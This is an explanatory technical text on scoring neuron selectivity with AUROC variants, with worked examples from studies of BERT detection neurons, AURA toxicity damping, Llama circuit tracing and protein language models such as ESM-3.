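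Choosing the better of two directions also raises the score that a neuron unrelated to the concept gets by chance. Its two-sided score averages about 0.8 standard errors above 0.5, which is about 0.523 with 100 concept tokens and many other tokens.

The signed score has a similar bias for some neurons. If a neuron's activations are positive half of the time, a random group of tokens with mostly positive activations will usually have a high A, and a group with mostly negative activations will usually have a low A. The average signed score of random groups is then about 0.7 standard errors above 0.5. The score has no such bias for a neuron with only positive activations. Comparing against random groups of tokens corrects for the bias, as long as the researcher applies the same sign rule to them.

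### A two-sided cut-off in BERT

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) used a two-sided AUROC cut-off to look for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text, keeping those above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict Mann–Whitney test. Its "neurons" are the 9,216 numbers that BERT's 12 layers output at a special token at the start of each text. With about 3,000 texts of each kind in each training set, an AUROC of roughly 0.54 is enough to pass the test, so the test excluded almost no neurons that the AUROC cut-off had not already excluded.

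A two-sided score suits these numbers better than a signed one. The numbers have no output vectors of their own, so the argument about zero does not apply to them. Blicharz and Grunwald also rescaled each number to an average of zero before training their classifiers, so a negative value means only that the number was below its average.

They compared this selection with their main method, L1-regularized logistic regression. This method trains one classifier on all the neurons, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, then keeps the neurons with nonzero weights. The table shows results for text from six AI models, averaged over 15 runs. The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The last column is estimated from the other three.

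| Source of AI text | Kept by AUROC | Kept by L1 | Overlap | In both sets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 64 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 15 |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 43 |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 38 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 17 |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude from overlaps of 0.05 to 0.19 that the AUROC and L1 methods select largely different neurons. This is true for GPT-2 and Cohere, but for the other four models the overlap is low mainly because the AUROC set is much larger. With 491 neurons in the AUROC set and 74 in the L1 set, for example, the overlap could not exceed 0.151 even if all 74 were in both. In these four models, between about two thirds and six sevenths of the L1 neurons also passed the AUROC cut-off.

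An AUROC cut-off keeps every copy of a redundant neuron, while an L1 penalty tends to keep only a few. L1 can also keep a neuron with an AUROC near 0.5 if that neuron corrects the errors of others. AUROC is therefore better for finding every neuron related to a concept, and L1 for finding a small set that works well together.

The paper also reports how much accuracy drops for each set, but we can't tell from these figures which selection is better. An appendix describes the test as keeping only the selected neurons and replacing all the others with their averages. Yet its L1 figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which replaced the selected neurons. If the appendix test also replaced the selected neurons, accuracy with MPT text may have dropped more for the AUROC neurons (6.90 percentage points against 0.05) only because 784 neurons were replaced instead of 61.

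### Neurons that respond with both signs

A neuron can have strongly positive activations on some concept tokens and strongly negative ones on others. Suppose the concept activations are 2.0, 1.8, −1.9 and −2.2, and the non-concept activations are 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Two concept activations are above all the non-concept ones and two are below, so A is 12/24, or 0.5. The concept activations are tied at two positive and two negative, but the tie doesn't affect the score because A and 1 − A are both 0.5. The two-sided score is also 0.5.

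The absolute-value score is 1 because every concept activation is at least 1.8 from zero and every other activation is at most 0.4 from zero. This score reflects that the neuron reacts to the concept, but not that its activation is positive for some examples of the concept and negative for others.

Split-sign scoring treats a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate detectors. The positive side keeps the positive activations and sets the rest to zero, giving 2.0, 1.8, 0 and 0 on the concept tokens and 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the others. The values 2.0 and 1.8 are each higher than all six values on the other tokens, which adds 12 to the count. Each zero on the concept tokens is lower than 0.3 and 0.1 and ties with the other four values. A tie counts as half, so the two zeros add 2 each. The AUROC is (12 + 4)/24 = 0.667.

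The score for the negative side uses the activations with their signs reversed and any resulting negative values set to zero. The values for the concept tokens become 0, 0, 1.9 and 2.2, and those for the other tokens become 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The AUROC is (12 + 3)/24 = 0.625.

Neither score is high, because each side responds to only half of the concept tokens. Even if the neuron's activation were zero on every non-concept token, each side would reach only 0.75. A neuron that responds strongly to every concept token can therefore have a modest split-sign score.

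Splitting works best when each sign has its own meaning. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) separately collected the texts with the highest and lowest activations for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had a language model describe each side. One neuron's lowest activations were on text about the Pacific Northwest, including Puget Sound and the Strait of Juan de Fuca, and its highest were mostly on text containing "east" or "eastern".

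If this pattern holds across the neuron's whole range, the signed score would be high for "Pacific Northwest" and for "east", since each concept lies at one end. For a broader concept that covers both, it could fall to around 0.5. Arora and colleagues list a similar case in their tables, neuron 5918 in layer 23. Its positive side is described as "each", "one", "every one" and similar terms, and its negative side as phrases with "none of". A researcher who labeled all such quantity words as one concept might miss the neuron.

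A low signed score can therefore mean that the concept is too broad. If the absolute-value score is much higher, it is worth checking which concept tokens have positive activations and which have negative ones.

### When the majority is narrow

Step 4 depends only on whether most concept activations are positive or negative, so a tiny change in the activations can reverse the signed score. Suppose A is 0.95 and 49% of the concept activations are positive. Most are negative, so S is 0.05. If the positive share rises to 51% and A stays the same, S jumps to 0.95.

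This can happen when the concept activations are centered on zero and the other activations are well below zero. For example, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and −2.33 give an A of 0.95. Raising the concept mean from −0.025 to +0.025 increases the share of concept activations that are positive from 49% to 51% but changes A by only about 0.004.

The size of the jump is |2A − 1|, so it is largest for the neurons that separate the groups best. The standard error of A does not account for this jump. If the true share of positive activations is 51%, a sample of 100 concept tokens will have mostly negative activations nearly 40% of the time.

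A slightly negative background can also hide a strong positive response. Suppose a neuron's activations are just below zero on 95% of ordinary tokens. On 45% of plural nouns, its activations are strongly positive and higher than on any other token, while the remaining 55% look like ordinary tokens. Then

A = 0.45 + 0.55 × ½ = 0.725

About 52% of the plural nouns (0.55 × 0.95) have negative activations, so S is only 0.275. If the neuron responded strongly to half of the plural nouns instead, A and S would both be 0.75. The counting step weights activations of −0.01 and +10 equally, so a large number of weak activations can outweigh the strong ones.

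Pomerants and colleagues do not specify what to do when equally many concept activations are positive and negative. If A is 0.95, the score could then be either 0.95 or 0.05. Such ties are rare in large samples, but zeros cause a similar problem. A gated neuron with ReLU has an activation of exactly zero whenever its gate is closed. Suppose 60% of the concept activations are zero, 30% are positive and 10% are negative. A program that uses 1 − A unless more than half of all the concept activations are positive would reverse the score, even though most of the nonzero activations are positive.

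Reporting S together with the share of concept activations that are positive would reveal all of these cases. The direction is reliable when that share is near 0% or 100%. Near 50%, the two-sided and absolute-value scores are more informative.

### Concepts that are each other's opposite

The signed score can tie when two concepts divide the tokens between them. For example, Pomerants and colleagues include both "polar" and "non-polar" amino acids in their list. If every token is one or the other and the AUROC for "polar" is A, then the AUROC for "non-polar" is 1 − A, because the two groups are swapped.

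If most polar tokens have negative activations and most non-polar tokens have positive ones, the signed score S reverses the AUROC for "polar" but not for "non-polar". Both scores are then 1 − A, where A is the AUROC for "polar" before the reversal. S therefore does not distinguish between "negative for polar" and "positive for non-polar", which describe the same ranking of tokens.

The size of the activations can show which concept is the better label. If the activations are −3, −2.5 and −2 on polar tokens and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on non-polar ones, S is 1 for both concepts, but the absolute-value score is 1 for "polar" and 0 for "non-polar". Nearly all of what the neuron adds to the residual stream comes from polar tokens, so "polar" is the better label.

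If most activations in both groups have the same sign, there is no such tie, because the two signed scores add up to 1. In the "positive and lower" example, S is 0.042 for the concept and 0.958 for the rest, which correctly identifies the group the neuron responds to. The two-sided score is 0.958 for both, because it always gives a concept and its opposite the same score. The signed score's main advantage is that it can distinguish the two, which matters when the goal is to label neurons and not just to find informative ones.

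In practice, a few tokens unrelated to polarity may break the tie. Protein sequences also have start and end tokens, which are neither polar nor non-polar. Pomerants and colleagues exclude mask tokens when they score amino-acid concepts, but they do not mention excluding start and end tokens. If these tokens count as "other" for both concepts, they could determine which label a neuron gets.

### Concepts in the middle of the range

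All of these scores assume that a concept's activations lie toward one or both ends of a neuron's range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts can occupy different parts of the range. Their neurons were individual values in the layer outputs of GPT-2, BERT and Llama 3.2, not MLP neurons. In GPT-2, a neuron's activations on each concept roughly followed a bell curve, and in the most relevant neurons the curves for different concepts overlapped little.

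Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on concept tokens and −1, 0, 2 and 3 on other tokens. A, S and the two-sided score are all 0.5, and the absolute-value score is 0.375. Yet the range from 0.9 to 1.1 contains all the concept activations and no others. The Jensen–Shannon distance would detect this neuron's selectivity because it compares whole distributions.

Haider and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model by setting a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within such a range, which covered about 98.8% of the concept's bell curve. This reduced unwanted effects on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with always setting the neuron to zero. The approach may fit MLP neurons less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe these neurons' activations as heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

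### Which score to use

| Question | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Are activations higher on the concept than elsewhere? | Plain AUROC, A | Depends on the arbitrary sign of a gated neuron |
| Does the concept drive the neuron toward one extreme, measured from zero? | Signed score, S | Can reverse when about half of the concept activations are positive |
| Can a single threshold separate the concept from the rest, in either direction? | Two-sided score | Does not show which group the neuron responds to |
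| Does the neuron contribute more to the residual stream on the concept, whatever the sign? | AUROC of absolute values | Merges opposite responses |
| Does each sign of the neuron have a concept of its own? | Split-sign scores | Cannot exceed 0.75 on either side if the concept is divided evenly between the signs |
| Does the concept push the neuron away from its usual activation? | Signed score after subtracting the usual activation | Depends on how the researcher defines "usual" |
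| Does the concept have a range of activations to itself? | Jensen–Shannon distance | Depends on how the researcher estimates the distributions |

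## Scoring only the strongest positive activations

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model on a large body of text, sort the tokens by activation and read the passages at the top of the list. If the top 20 all contain plural nouns, the researcher labels the neuron "plural nouns". This method needs no concept labels in advance, so it is useful for suggesting what a neuron might detect. It is less reliable as a measure of selectivity because it uses only a tiny part of the ranking and, in a gated MLP, misses strong negative activations.

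In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues used the method by having people read the top texts and note what they had in common. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had a language model read the texts instead. Choi and colleagues added a selection step when they described the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Arora and colleagues, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and Choi and colleagues kept the one that let a specially trained model best predict the neuron's real activations.

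### The top of the list and the whole ranking

Suppose a data set has 1,000 plural nouns and 100,000 other tokens. One neuron has very high activations on 50 of the plural nouns, and its activations on the other 950 look just like those on ordinary tokens. Its top 20 contains nothing but plural nouns, but its AUROC is

A = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × ½ = 0.525

A second neuron has higher activations on every plural noun than on 99% of the other tokens, so its AUROC is 0.99. The remaining 1%, which is 1,000 tokens, all have higher activations than any plural noun, so the neuron's top 20 tokens include no plural nouns.

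A top-20 list therefore puts almost no limit on the AUROC. With these group sizes, a neuron could have 20 plural nouns at the top and the other 980 at the bottom, for an AUROC of 0.02. It could also have 20 other tokens at the top, followed by all the plural nouns, for an AUROC of 0.9998. The neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski selected for two-word phrases are a real example of a high AUROC with almost no concept tokens at the top.

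Which measure is more useful depends on the question. With a high threshold, the first neuron would be a precise detector of plural nouns, but it would miss 95% of them. The list also shows where the neuron adds most to the residual stream, whereas AUROC counts every token in a group equally. But a label based on the list may be wrong for most of the tokens on which the neuron is active.

### Descriptions that hold below the peak

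*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how well descriptions still fit further down the list. The paper's own method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weights instead of its activations. It multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token predictions, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary.

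If a weight vector represents a single concept, a few of these numbers should be extreme and the rest close to the average. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) ÷ σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is the number for one vocabulary token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0, and a distribution with rare extreme values has a high one. ROTATE turns the weight vector to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original direction. It then masks the tokens responsible for the extreme values and repeats the process, so that the next round finds a different direction. After 50 rounds, it has 50 directions, called vocabulary channels, each of which should correspond to one concept.

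The method requires text to describe the channels but not to find them. A language model describes each channel from the channel's 50 strongest vocabulary tokens and up to five top-activating passages. Another step combines the channel descriptions into a description of the neuron.

The researchers compared these descriptions with two other sets on 150 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first set came from Choi and colleagues. A language model wrote the second from each neuron's top 20 passages and the vocabulary tokens closest to its input weights. For each passage, a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained the activation. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a description won only if the model chose it both times.

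On passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. ROTATE was nearly tied with the second alternative on the top 100 passages from the same text collection, but its lead grew at ranks 100 to 500. Descriptions based on peak activations thus fit the top passages well but the next few hundred less well.

The comparison does not isolate the cause, because a description built from dozens of channels may cover more topics, which would help it with any varied set of passages. In a collection of a million tokens, rank 500 is also still within the highest 0.05%, so the test does not measure how well any of the descriptions fit typical activations.

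### One end instead of two

Suppose a neuron has activations of about −4 on plural nouns and between −0.5 and 0.5 on all other tokens. If we rank tokens by activation, the top of the list contains unrelated tokens with activations near 0.5. A researcher reading these would probably conclude that the neuron has no clear function, or see a pattern where there is none. The bottom of the list is all plural nouns, so the plain AUROC is 0 and the signed score is 1.

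This problem does not arise with ReLU neurons. Lengthening the list does not help in a gated MLP, because the plural nouns would still come last, so the researcher also has to read the most negative activations.

Sorting by absolute value puts strong positive and strong negative activations in one list, where the larger ones can displace the smaller. If a neuron reaches −10 on thousands of tokens with one concept and only +4 on tokens with another, the top 20 by absolute value will show only the first concept, while separate lists for positive and negative activations will show both.

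### AUROC computed from maxima

Even AUROC can miss negative responses when it is computed from maximum activations. AURA, Suau and colleagues' method for making language models less toxic, computes it this way. Its labels apply to whole sentences, so it needs one number per sentence from each unit. It takes the unit's highest value over the sentence's tokens, before any nonlinearity, and computes the AUROC of these maxima for separating toxic from non-toxic sentences.

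AURA then multiplies the unit's value by a damping factor:

α = 1 − 2(A − 0.5)

A perfect detector of toxic sentences gets a factor of 0, which silences it. An AUROC of 0.75 gives a factor of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.5 gives 1, which changes nothing. Units with an AUROC below 0.5 also stay unchanged, because the formula would otherwise amplify them. For example, an AUROC of 0.1 would give a factor of 1.8. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the lowest factors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

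About half of the units unrelated to toxicity will score slightly above 0.5 by chance. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, the standard error of a chance score is 0.014, so a unit one standard error above 0.5 is multiplied by 0.97 and hardly changes. Setting every unit that scores above 0.5 to zero does far more damage. In MPT-7B, a model without gates, it raised perplexity from about 6 to more than 1,000.

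The table shows how a maximum can hide a negative response. Each sentence has two tokens, and A compares the one toxic sentence with the one non-toxic sentence.

| Unit | Toxic sentence | Non-toxic sentence | Maxima | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.0, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 |
| Signs reversed | 3.0, −0.1 | 0.2, −0.3 | 3.0 and 0.2 | 1 |
| Original with one small change | −3.0, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 1 |

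The original unit's strongest response is −3.0 on the toxic sentence, but AURA uses only the 0.1 and does not silence the unit. If all the signs were reversed, AURA would silence it. In the last row, AURA silences the unit because 0.4 is higher than 0.3, again without using the −3.0.

A signed or two-sided score computed from the same maxima could not reliably fix this, because the maxima exclude the −3.0. In the first row, 1 − A happens to give the right answer, but that result depends entirely on the small positive values. To detect a negative response, the researcher has to record either each sentence's minimum along with its maximum, or the value farthest from zero.

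Maxima also depend on sentence length. If a unit's values are random and independent, the higher of two sentence maxima is more likely to come from the longer sentence because it has more tokens. For sentences of 40 and 20 tokens, the probability is 40/60. If every toxic sentence were twice as long as every non-toxic one, a useless unit would have an AUROC of about 0.67, and AURA would reduce its value by a third. Comparing sentences of similar length would remove this effect.

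A maximum still makes sense when the label applies to a whole sentence, because one insult can make a 50-token sentence toxic. A unit with a value of 5 on the insult and 0 elsewhere would average only 0.1, but its maximum would be 5.

### What AURA counts as a neuron

In gated models, AURA scores the outputs of three projections. In Mistral-7B, each layer has 14,336 gate inputs, 14,336 linear-branch values and 4,096 down-projection outputs, which makes 1,048,576 units across the 32 layers. AURA does not score the product value, which is the activation in the sense used here. Instead, it scores each neuron as two units, each with its own AUROC and damping factor. The down-projection outputs are sums over all the neurons in the layer.

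Ignoring low AUROCs is reasonable for gate inputs, because a gate whose inputs are lower on toxic sentences than on others tends to close on toxic text. It is harder to justify for the linear branch, whose sign is arbitrary. AURA might damp a neuron but ignore its sign-reversed equivalent, although both have the same effect on the model.

Damping a gate input is meant to weaken the neuron, but it can slightly strengthen it when the input is negative. Halving a gate input of 3 lowers the gate value from 2.86 to 1.23. But halving a gate input of −3 changes the gate value from −0.14 to −0.27, because SiLU is farther from zero at −1.5 than at −3. If the linear branch is 4, the product goes from −0.57 to −1.09.

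### How well AURA works

AURA still reduced toxicity substantially. The table shows the probability that a classifier labels at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt as toxic. The comparison method sets the units with the highest AUROCs to zero. Suau and colleagues chose how many units to zero separately for each model, whereas AURA has no settings to tune.

| Model | Type of MLP | Unchanged | Top units set to zero | AURA |
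|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | not gated | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
| MPT-7B | not gated | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 |
| Llama-2-7B | gated | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 |

In Mistral-7B, AURA lowered toxicity from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.24 to 6.96. The average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests stayed at 57.2%. For 100 prompts, human raters compared continuations generated with and without AURA. They found the AURA version less toxic in 37% of cases and more toxic in 12%, but also less coherent in 39% and more coherent in 10%.

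Setting units to zero worked better than AURA in both gated models, and in Mistral-7B it also raised perplexity less, to 6.78. But in Llama-2-7B, zeroing lowered the average test score by 4 points, while AURA left it almost unchanged. Suau and colleagues point to SwiGLU as an important difference between the models but do not explain its effect. Missed negative responses cannot explain why zeroing beat AURA, because both methods choose units by the same AUROC of maxima, but they could cause both methods to overlook some units worth changing.

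Choosing units by AUROC matters. When Suau and colleagues damped random units in MPT-7B instead, perplexity got worse and toxicity barely changed. A similar test on units with AUROCs well below 0.5 would show how much AURA loses by ignoring them.

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) extends AURA to models that process both images and text. It uses the same damping factor and takes each unit's maximum activation over all image and text tokens. It replaces the fixed AUROC cut-off of 0.5 with an adjustable one, but still does not damp units with low AUROCs. The method reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 45.0% to 4.5%.

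To find the units, Wang and colleagues used 2,163 pairs of examples, in which one example has a toxic response and the other has a safe rewrite of it. This pairing could create another problem with maxima. If both examples in a pair start with the same image, a unit has the same values on the image tokens in both. A unit whose maximum always falls on an image token would then have an AUROC of 0.5, even if it responded differently to the two texts.

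### A separate label for each sign

The most direct way to fix a one-sided list is to treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, do this using the two-sided descriptions by Choi and colleagues, and add a plus or minus sign to the neuron's name. For example, L23/N8079− is the negative side of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

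Neurons that matter for a task often act through negative activations. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, such as neurons for Texas, states and capitals. By their labels, 13 of the 23 act through negative activations. A list of these 13 neurons' highest activations would show text unrelated to their role in the answer.

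L23/N8079− contributed more than any other neuron to the model naming a capital. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions that ask for a state capital. For most questions, this alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

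The sign matters for an experiment like this. Multiplying an activation of −2 by 1.5 gives −3, which strengthens the neuron's effect, but adding 1 gives −1, which weakens it. A researcher who assumed that a higher activation always means a stronger response would wrongly expect adding 1 to strengthen the effect.

Another neuron, L19/N12056, came from a grammar task in the base version of the model. The model reads a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to continue with "have", not "has". Among the neurons listed for the noun that determines the verb, this one had the highest score for its contribution to the choice. Arora and colleagues report that it activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "The most common types". Its positive activations are less consistent, but seem to occur on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

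A list of the highest activations would therefore suggest a neuron for verbs in other languages and miss its role in English grammar. The automatic descriptions do not make that role obvious either. The description for the negative side begins "direct references to objects or concepts". Separate lists show the relevant passages, but a person had to read them to notice that the subjects were plural.

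### The AUROC tables in the Transluce paper

All the AUROC tables in the same paper use attribution scores, as in the addition experiment, so they measure when a neuron contributes to an answer, not how well its activation detects a concept. Arora and colleagues note that in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found neurons for features such as the last digit of a sum. Arora and colleagues aimed to show that such neurons contribute to the model's answers.

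Ties have a visible effect on these scores. In one experiment, the model gave the opposites of six words in nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. The table of language neurons contains the value 0.917 many times, often alongside an average attribution of 0.00% for the other languages. A neuron gets exactly this score if it contributes on five of the six prompts in its language and has an attribution of zero on the sixth and on all 48 others:

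A = 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × ½ = 0.917

The many zeros probably arise because Arora and colleagues keep only neurons above a minimum attribution on each prompt. A score of 0.917 in this table may just mean that the neuron fell below that minimum on one prompt. With six prompts per language, the score is weak evidence of how the neuron would behave on other text.

### Different concepts at the two ends

Avrahamy and colleagues give an example of a neuron whose positive and negative activations correspond to different concepts, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Its highest activations are on technical text about negative and positive values. It reaches 2.76 on a line of code with comparisons and minus signs, and 2.74 on a sentence explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). Its lowest activations are on text about delays and long periods, such as −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817". The strongest activation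 in these examples is therefore negative, and a list of top activations would omit it.

The neuron's weights explain both responses. Its gate weights contain one channel for words like "negative" and another for "until", so either kind of text can open the gate. The linear branch sets the sign, which is positive on the text about negative and positive values, and negative on the text with "until".

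The output vector's effects match the inputs that activate the neuron. A positive activation makes words such as "negative" and "positive" more likely, while a negative activation reverses the output vector and makes "wasn't", "until" and "wait" more likely. Positive and negative activations therefore differ in both what triggers them and how they change the prediction.

ROTATE uses this structure to produce two descriptions of each neuron. It divides the linear branch's channels by whether their extreme vocabulary values are mostly positive or mostly negative, then combines each group with all the gate channels. In a preliminary test on 20 neurons, descriptions based on this division won more comparisons than descriptions that used all the linear channels for both signs.

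One of the paper's own tests uses a one-sided measure. To check a gate channel's description, the researchers had a language model write 40 sentences that fit it and 40 that did not, then compared the neuron's highest activation in each. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Using the highest value makes sense for gate values, which can never be far below zero. With product values, the same test could reject a correct description of text that makes the neuron's activation strongly negative.

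Examining both ends of the activation range still misses the middle, where OLMo-7B's neuron 31.9634 responds to contexts in which "again" is likely.

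## The signed score applied to protein language models

Pomerants and colleagues used the signed score to label nearly 7,000 neurons that help two protein language models complete repeated sequences. Some of the clearest detectors have strongly negative activations on their concept, so a plain AUROC would have scored them near 0. The scores are weaker evidence that neurons follow biochemical categories, because any neuron that responds differently to different amino acids will score well on at least one concept in a long list.

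### Completing a repeated segment

Many proteins contain the same segment twice because an error in DNA copying duplicated part of a gene. The two copies then mutate separately, so they often end up similar but not identical. A model that detects the repeat can use one copy to predict missing amino acids in the other.

The study tested ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM-C, with 600 million. ESM-3 learned from sequences and from data on protein structure and function, while ESM-C learned from sequences alone. The researchers gave both models only sequences as input.

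Each test protein contains one segment exactly twice, with one amino acid hidden in one of the copies. The table shows how often the models filled it in correctly.

| Type of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence, identical copies | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural protein, identical copies | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural protein, up to half of the positions differ | 79.0% | 79.7% |

In the third version, the hidden amino acid is the same in both copies but is next to one that differs, so the model cannot rely on an exact match of the surrounding amino acids. Most failures occurred in short repeats with many differences. ESM-3 was right only 45% of the time when the copies had at most 10 amino acids and differed at more than a quarter of positions.

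The neuron analysis uses about 3,000 proteins of this third type, all of which the models completed with more than 80% accuracy, so it describes only how the models succeed.

### Choosing the neurons

To find the neurons that matter for the task, the researchers altered each protein so that the model could no longer copy the right answer. They replaced every amino acid in the complete copy with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a standard table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution.

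They estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching with integrated gradients:

importance ≈ (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × average gradient

The gradient measures how much the log probability of the correct answer changes when the activation changes slightly. The method averages the gradient over five steps between the two versions. A positive importance means the neuron's response to the real repeat makes the correct answer more likely.

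The researchers then looked for a small set of components that preserves the model's performance. They replaced the activations of everything outside the set with the values from the altered protein and computed

faithfulness = (L_set − L_altered) ÷ (L_original − L_altered)

where each L is an average log probability of the correct answer. If L is −0.2 on the original proteins, −3.2 on the altered ones and −0.65 with only the chosen set intact, faithfulness is 2.55/3 = 0.85.

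Nearly all MLP blocks were needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, but keeping only the neurons with the largest absolute importance, an average of 2.8% per layer in ESM-3 and 7.6% in ESM-C, still gave about 0.80.

The researchers repeated the search five times on different samples of proteins and kept the neurons that appeared at least four times. This left 3,394 neurons in ESM-3 (1.7% of the total) and 3,510 in ESM-C (3.2%). The selection varied considerably between samples. Of the neurons that appeared at least once, only 36% of 9,461 in ESM-3 and 18% of 19,233 in ESM-C met the four-sample threshold.

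The choice of altered sequence could also affect which neurons seem important. To check this in ESM-3, the researchers scrambled the order of the amino acids in the complete copy instead of substituting them. This search recovered 83% of the original neurons and 73.5% of those the researchers had matched to substitution groups or other biological categories.

### The list of concepts

The concepts in the paper's list add up to 166, counting duplicates.

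| Type of concept | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 2 | inside a repeated segment; aligned with the hidden amino acid |
| Single amino acids | 20 | phenylalanine (F) |
| Substitution groups | 110 | aspartate, glutamate and asparagine (D, E, N) |
| Polarity, attraction to water, and size | 10 | non-polar; hydrophobic; very small |
| Chemical class, charge, aromatic ring and hydrogen bonding | 16 | acidic; positively charged; hydrogen donor |
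| Preferred local structure | 4 | helix former; helix breaker |
| Special tokens | 4 | start token; start or end token |

A substitution group is a set of amino acids in which every pair has a BLOSUM62 score of zero or more, meaning that evolution tolerates or favors swapping them. BLOSUM62 yields 46 pairs, 41 groups of three, 19 of four and 4 of five. Many groups overlap. For example, D and E form one group, D, E and N form another, and D, E and serine (S) form a third.

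Nine concepts from other rows contain exactly the same amino acids as a substitution group, so there are at most 157 different concepts. For example, the set containing only D and E appears as "acidic", "negatively charged", "hydrogen acceptor" and a substitution group. In their charts, Pomerants and colleagues count a neuron with any of these labels under substitution groups, so the size of that category doesn't show whether neurons follow evolutionary substitution or chemistry.

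### Matching neurons to concepts

Each neuron receives the concept on which its signed score is highest. The researchers leave some tokens out of both groups when they compute these scores:

- For amino-acid and biochemical concepts, they exclude mask tokens, which stand in for hidden amino acids.
- For repeat concepts, they exclude any additional repeated segments, because the model may recognize those too.
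- They also exclude tokens within two positions of a repeat's boundary, where they noticed that neurons often activate.

The boundary rule probably raises the scores for repeats, since activations just outside a segment would otherwise count as errors.

A neuron needs a score of at least 0.99 to receive a special-token label or the label "aligned with the hidden amino acid". Below that, the researchers found that neurons did not have the specific response these labels imply. A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a protein has 200 tokens, including two copies of a 15-token segment, and a neuron has the same high activation on all 30 repeat tokens. Only one of them is the aligned token. It ties with 29 of the other 199 tokens and beats the rest, so the neuron's AUROC for "aligned" is

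1 − ½ × 29/199 = 0.927

Neuron 2850 in layer 38 of ESM-3 scores 0.993 for the aligned token, even though it doesn't distinguish that token from the rest of the repeat. Even at 0.99, about two other tokens in a 200-token protein could have higher activations.

The other concepts have no minimum score, although some of the paper's analyses include only neurons with at least 0.75. That cut-off admits labels that are partly wrong. Suppose each amino acid makes up 5% of the tokens, and a neuron responds equally strongly to D, E and N. On the other 17, its activations are lower and unrelated to the amino acid. Its scores for four possible labels would be:

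| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| D, E, N | 1 |
| D, E | 0.972 |
| D | 0.947 |
| D, E, S | 0.804 |

The highest-scoring label is correct in this case. But if the list did not contain "D, E, N", the neuron would get the incomplete label "D, E", with a score of 0.972. The label "D, E, S" passes the 0.75 cut-off even though it omits N and includes an amino acid that the neuron does not respond to.

### What the neurons detect

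In both models, the most common labels were single amino acids, followed by substitution groups. Early-layer neurons scored higher than those in the middle and late layers, and almost all neurons scored far above the random baseline.

Many neurons in the middle and late layers matched the concept "inside a repeated segment". In ESM-3, these neurons appear in about the same layers as the induction heads, which are attention heads that attend from the masked position to the aligned token in the other instance of the segment and copy its amino acid. This overlap suggests that the neurons and heads are connected, but it does not show which influences the other.

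ESM-3 had more neurons than ESM-C for concepts based on chemistry or local structure, not counting concepts that coincide with substitution groups. Several of its neurons respond to glycine (G) and proline (P), which disrupt the spiral shape called an alpha helix. Neuron 3282 in layer 2, for example, has strongly positive activations on both. The researchers found no such neurons in ESM-C and suggest that ESM-3's training on structure and function may explain the difference.

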